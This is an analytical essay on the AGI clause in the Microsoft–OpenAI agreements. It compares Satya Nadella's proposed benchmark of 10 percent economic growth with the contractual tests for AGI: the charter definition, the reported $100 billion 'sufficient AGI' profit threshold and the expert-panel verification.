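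But the benchmark Levy wants to keep was hardly public. Outsiders did not know who sat on the panel or what standard it would use, and no published term required the panel to explain its verdict. The Decoder called AGI a "bargaining chip" in the contract, and the report that OpenAI considered invoking the clause over a coding agent supports that description.

A single declaration may also have been the wrong way to mark AGI's arrival. Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* that Brockman told reporters AGI had come in bits and pieces, not in the one big moment he had once expected. If he is right, any date the board picked would have been arbitrary, and the companies would have picked it with money in mind.

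On balance, the public lost little information when the clause was removed, but it did lose a challenger to OpenAI's claims about AGI. Under the October terms, a false declaration of AGI would have hurt Microsoft badly, so Microsoft would have contested a weak one, and a panel of experts would have had to rule on the dispute. OpenAI can now use the term AGI freely, and Siegler sees no downside for the company in using it as marketing.

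The other worry is that the clause limited commercial control of AGI and nothing has replaced it. This is fair, but it applies mostly to the October 2025 agreement, which gave Microsoft rights to models made after AGI. The April amendment loosened Microsoft's hold by letting OpenAI offer the same models through Amazon or any other company. That is an improvement for anyone who fears, as OpenAI's founders did, that a single company will control AGI. It doesn't help anyone who wanted AGI kept out of commerce altogether, which the published terms never promised.

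The remaining limits are inside OpenAI. Its nonprofit still controls the business, and a safety and security committee can halt the release of a model. Both limits depend on OpenAI's willingness to restrain itself. The clause did too, because OpenAI had the right to withhold AGI from Microsoft and gave up that right in October 2025 as part of a deal that let it restructure.

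## Nadella's 10 percent growth test compared with the contract terms

In February 2025, while OpenAI was seeking Microsoft's approval for its restructuring, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Nadella. Patel pointed out that Microsoft's AI revenue, then $13 billion a year, would grow tenfold in about four years if the trend held, and asked whether that would require AGI. Nadella replied that the first thing to look for was economic growth. In the transcript, Patel's *Satya Nadella*, Nadella called it "nonsensical benchmark hacking" for AI companies to claim an AGI milestone for themselves. "The real benchmark is: the world growing at 10%," he said.

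Nadella reasoned that people who compare AI to the Industrial Revolution should expect similar growth. He thought the biggest winners would be the ordinary businesses that use AI, and that their higher productivity would show up in national output. Patel then asked why Microsoft was spending $80 billion on computing and not $800 billion if it expected growth like that. Nadella answered that supply and demand had to match at some point. He seems to have meant 10 percent as a standard for the industry to meet, not as a forecast on which he was ready to base Microsoft's spending.

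A month later he gave a slightly different version at the annual meeting of Madrona, a Seattle venture capital firm. According to Madrona's *AI, Ambition, and a $3 Trillion Vision* (2025), he would say AGI had arrived when "the developed world is growing at 10%". He reasoned that a company that spent $100 billion on data centres would need to earn roughly $100 billion a year from them. Customers would pay that much only if AI were worth several times more to them, which he said could not happen without broad economic growth.

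By this calculation, AI investment needs some growth to pay off, but less than 10 percent. When Patel interviewed Nadella again in November 2025, his co-host put the big cloud companies' capital spending for the following year at $500 billion. By Nadella's rule of thumb, they would need to earn $500 billion a year from it. If the AI were worth five times that to customers, the gain would be $2.5 trillion, a one-time increase of about 2 percent of world output, whereas 10 percent growth has to recur every year.

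The 10 percent figure seems to come from history rather than the contract terms. Nadella told Madrona that 10 percent "may have been the peak" of the Industrial Revolution. Economic historians generally put Britain's growth in that period below 3 percent a year, so his test would require AI to produce growth more than three times as fast.

He also left open whether he meant real growth, which excludes inflation. He told Patel that the developed world was growing at about 2 percent and that this was zero after inflation, but the usual growth figures already exclude inflation. He then mentioned 10 percent, 7 percent, and an "inflation-adjusted" 5 percent for the developed world, which is half of what he asked for at Madrona. The test only makes sense in real terms. World output in current dollars rose by more than 10 percent in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, because economies were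 recovering from the pandemic and prices were rising.

Nadella did not specify how long the growth must last, and the 2021 rebound shows why that matters. He also did not say how much of the growth AI must cause. China grew at about 10 percent a year for long stretches without AI, although the Madrona version excludes China by counting only developed countries.

### What Nadella has said since

On 28 October 2025, the day Microsoft and OpenAI announced that an expert panel would verify AGI, Nadella was still dismissing the term. According to a summary of his interview with the technology talk show TBPN (2025), he and Altman agreed that it had become "nonsensical" because people had redefined it so often. He preferred to speak of "jagged" intelligence, meaning that models excel at some tasks and are unreliable at others. He also expected technology's share of world output to rise from 4 or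 5 percent to between 10 and 15 percent over the next decade.

That forecast implies much less growth than the test requires. If technology grew from 5 to 15 percent of the economy in ten years while everything else grew at 2 percent a year, the whole economy would grow at about 3.1 percent a year. To reach 10 percent, the businesses that use AI would also have to grow much faster.

On Microsoft's earnings call the next day, an analyst asked Nadella about AGI. Nadella said he did not expect AGI, "as defined, at least, by us in our contract", to arrive "anytime soon", and that the new agreement made Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology more certain. He did not mention growth in his answer.

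In the November interview with Patel, Nadella said the Industrial Revolution took about 70 years to show up in economic growth because people had to change how they worked as well as what tools they used. He thought the same process might take 20 or 25 years with AI, and said he would "love to compress" it into 20 "if we're lucky".

Nadella kept the benchmark in 2026. In June, the hosts of the New York Times podcast Hard Fork asked him on stage whether recent progress had made 10 percent growth more likely. In its summary of the conversation, *Satya Nadella on Microsoft's OpenAI Deal, Xbox's Reset and the A.I. Economy* (2026) still gives 10 percent growth as his benchmark for AGI, with the added condition that companies must get as much value from the last unit of AI they use as they pay for it. Earlier in the conversation, he said that if models kept improving while the economy grew at 2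 percent, "this is not going to end well". He made a similar point to CNN in July, according to *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN* (Stanciuc, 2026).

By November Nadella sounded warmer towards AGI, a term he had called nonsensical a year before. Slashdot's *Satya Nadella Says He's AGI-Pilled Now* (2026) quotes a Verge report in which he calls himself "AGI-pilled", slang for convinced that AGI is coming, "in the sense that at an economy level" AI could change a great deal. He was still talking about AI's effects on the economy, and he did not say that AGI had arrived.

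### Four ways to recognise AGI

No published term of any agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI adopts Nadella's growth test, which was only an opinion he gave in public. Windows Central reported his February 2025 remarks alongside the contract's reported definition of AGI, so the two are easy to confuse. The table compares the growth test with the tests that had, or reportedly had, contractual force.

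| Test | Who decides | What it measures | Ability or effect | When it would register AGI | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charter definition | OpenAI's board | Whether a system outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Ability | As soon as the board is satisfied | Under the original terms, Microsoft gets no licence to AGI |
| Sufficient AGI (reported) | OpenAI presents evidence, which Microsoft cannot unreasonably reject | Whether a system can generate about $100 billion in total profit | Ability to earn | Possibly years before the profits arrive | Microsoft can lose access, perhaps only if the charter test is also met |
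| Expert panel | OpenAI declares and the panel verifies | Not public | Not public | After a declaration and a review | Under the October 2025 terms, exclusivity, the revenue share and access to research methods end |
| Growth test | Nobody in particular | Yearly growth in economic output | Effect | Probably years or decades after the ability exists | Nothing in any published contract |

An expert panel that used the growth test would have had very little to do, because government statisticians publish the growth figures anyway.

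Sufficient AGI is the contractual test closest to Nadella's, since both are about money. But OpenAI could have met the contractual test with a persuasive forecast, while Nadella's requires the growth to have happened. Even then, a cautious observer would wait for a second or third year of growth and for statisticians to revise the early figures.

The charter definition would also be hard to apply if Nadella is right that work keeps changing. When Patel asked whether AI would one day do everything a person can do on a computer, Nadella objected that such work is "not a static thing". An AI agent might sort his email, leaving him to review the three drafts that mattered. If an agent learned to do that too, "there will be a third thing". On this view, a system could outperform people at most of the work of 2026 but not at most of the work of 2030, so OpenAI's board would have had to choose which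 year's work to use.

### The size of 10 percent

World output is roughly $120 trillion a year. Growth of 3 percent, which is about normal, adds $3.6 trillion in one year, and growth of 10 percent would add $12 trillion. AI would therefore have to supply most of the $8.4 trillion difference in the first year and a larger amount each year after. An economy growing at 10 percent doubles in a little over seven years, compared with more than 23 years at 3 percent.

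The developed-world version of the test is easier to meet. Rich countries produce somewhat more than half of world output. If they grew at 10 percent and other countries at 4 percent, the whole world would grow at 7 or 8 percent, short of the 10 percent the original test requires. Nadella may not have noticed the difference, because he told Madrona that AI would reach every country at about the same time.

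By comparison, the $100 billion in the sufficient AGI threshold is less than 0.1 percent of one year's world output. Even that percentage overstates its relative size, because the $100 billion is a total that could build up over many years, while growth is a change in output from one year to the next. If OpenAI took ten years to earn the money, its profit would average $10 billion a year, or less than 0.01 percent of output.

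Profit also leaves out most of a technology's value, since customers keep much of the benefit. But even if customers gained ten times what OpenAI earned, the total would be $1 trillion spread over several years, which economists would struggle to detect in the growth figures. OpenAI could easily have passed the profit test without unusual growth in the world economy.

Patel used similar arithmetic to argue that Nadella could not avoid the question of AGI by talking about growth. He put total human wages at around $60 trillion, and said that adding tens of trillions of dollars in output would mean automating or supplementing labour on a vast scale, which "really depends on getting something like AGI working". This seems right to me for any lasting growth.

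### Where each test stands in December 2026

The growth test is far from being met. To reach 10 percent, world growth would have to more than triple, and growth in the developed world, which Nadella puts at around 2 percent, would have to rise fivefold.

The charter definition is much closer to being met, and people can reasonably disagree about whether AI meets it now. Brockman said in September that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI. *Satya Nadella's two frontiers of intelligence essay turns to AI costs* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Nadella now thinks AI is capable enough for much office work. But much office work is less than most economically valuable work. A board would have a decent case for declaring AGI today if it counted only work done on a computer, but a weak case if it counted all paid work.

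Sufficient AGI is harder to compare with Nadella's test, because nobody outside the companies knows whether its $100 billion profit threshold still applies after the October 2025 agreement. OpenAI has not earned that much. On the October 2025 earnings call, an analyst put the loss from Microsoft's OpenAI investment at $4.1 billion for a single quarter, and Hood attributed the increase entirely to Microsoft's share of OpenAI's losses. In November 2025, though, Patel said that the AI labs were projecting revenue of $100 billion a year by 2027 or 2028. A lab with that revenue and a 20 percent profit margin would need five years to make $100 billion in profit.

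Microsoft would have had to judge those projections, and Nadella's answer to Patel suggests how it might have judged them. He said that labs trying to raise money "have to put some numbers out there" to pay their computing bills. He praised what OpenAI and Anthropic had achieved but did not say he believed the numbers.

The panel has no known declaration to verify and, if Brockman was right about the contract, never will.

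### Did the test suit Microsoft?

Microsoft's interests give readers reason to be suspicious of Nadella's benchmark. When he proposed it, a declaration of AGI by OpenAI's board could have ended Microsoft's access to OpenAI's best technology, and he was telling the public that AI companies' own declarations were meaningless. His test would also have been met far too late to hurt Microsoft. If the growth takes 20 years to appear, counting from ChatGPT's release in 2022, the test would be met in about 2042, a decade after Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models expire.

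In Microsoft's defence, its leaders doubted that AGI would come soon, long before the clause became a problem. Its head of AI research was sceptical in 2018, and TBPN's summary says that Gates told Nadella the first $1 billion would probably be burned. But these doubts mostly came from people other than Nadella. Patel reminded him that he had written in his 2017 book of "birthing a new species" whose intelligence might have no upper limits. In 2023 Nadella still said that all bets were off at superintelligence.

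His statements after April 2026 are better evidence. The amendment that month left almost no money dependent on AGI. In June, the interviewer in Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies* remarked that the clock was ticking on Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology. Nadella replied that there were five years left and did not mention AGI. Yet he still used the growth benchmark that month, though he would no longer have needed it if it had been only a bargaining position.

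Nadella may repeat the test out of habit. Microsoft also has a commercial reason to like it, unrelated to the clause, because it makes its money selling software and computing to the businesses whose growth Nadella wants to count. A test based on the best model would favour OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The clause probably made the growth test more convenient for Nadella in 2025, but it does not seem to be why he holds the view.

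### Ability and benefit

The main objection to the growth test is that AGI could exist for years before growth rose enough to show it. Nadella himself has given most of the reasons why growth could lag. Companies have to reorganise their work around AI, which he expects to be slow. He told Patel that nobody can deploy a powerful system today unless a person accepts legal liability for it. He also thought democracies would resist a technology that left workers with nothing.

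A lab could also keep AGI for its own research, where it would barely affect the growth figures at first. Growth statistics can also leave out benefits that people get cheaply. If a free AI tutor replaces a paid one, measured output may even fall.

Nadella's 10 percent growth test is useless as a warning. In September 2026 he said that superintelligence must stay under human control (Compton, 2026, *Microsoft CEO says superintelligence must remain 'under human control'*). Anyone who waited for 10 percent growth before working on that control would start much too late.

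The best reply is that Nadella is measuring whether people are better off, which he cares about more than when a machine becomes able to do something. His other statements fit this reading. In Latent Space's *Satya Nadella* (2026), he says the "true eval" of AI is whether people can do valuable new things with it. He has also argued repeatedly that AI companies need "social permission" to continue, most recently in remarks covered by Revell's *Microsoft CEO has a warning about the AI race* (2026), where he warned the industry against presenting AI as a way to eliminate jobs.

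Growth is a sensible measure of whether the money spent on AI has paid off, and a company would find it much harder to game than a test score. But the contract had to establish what OpenAI had built, which is a different question. Growth is also an incomplete measure of benefit. Nadella told Patel that in a stable democracy "you can't just have a return on capital and no return on labor", and an economy could grow at 10 percent with almost all of the gains going to the owners of data centres.
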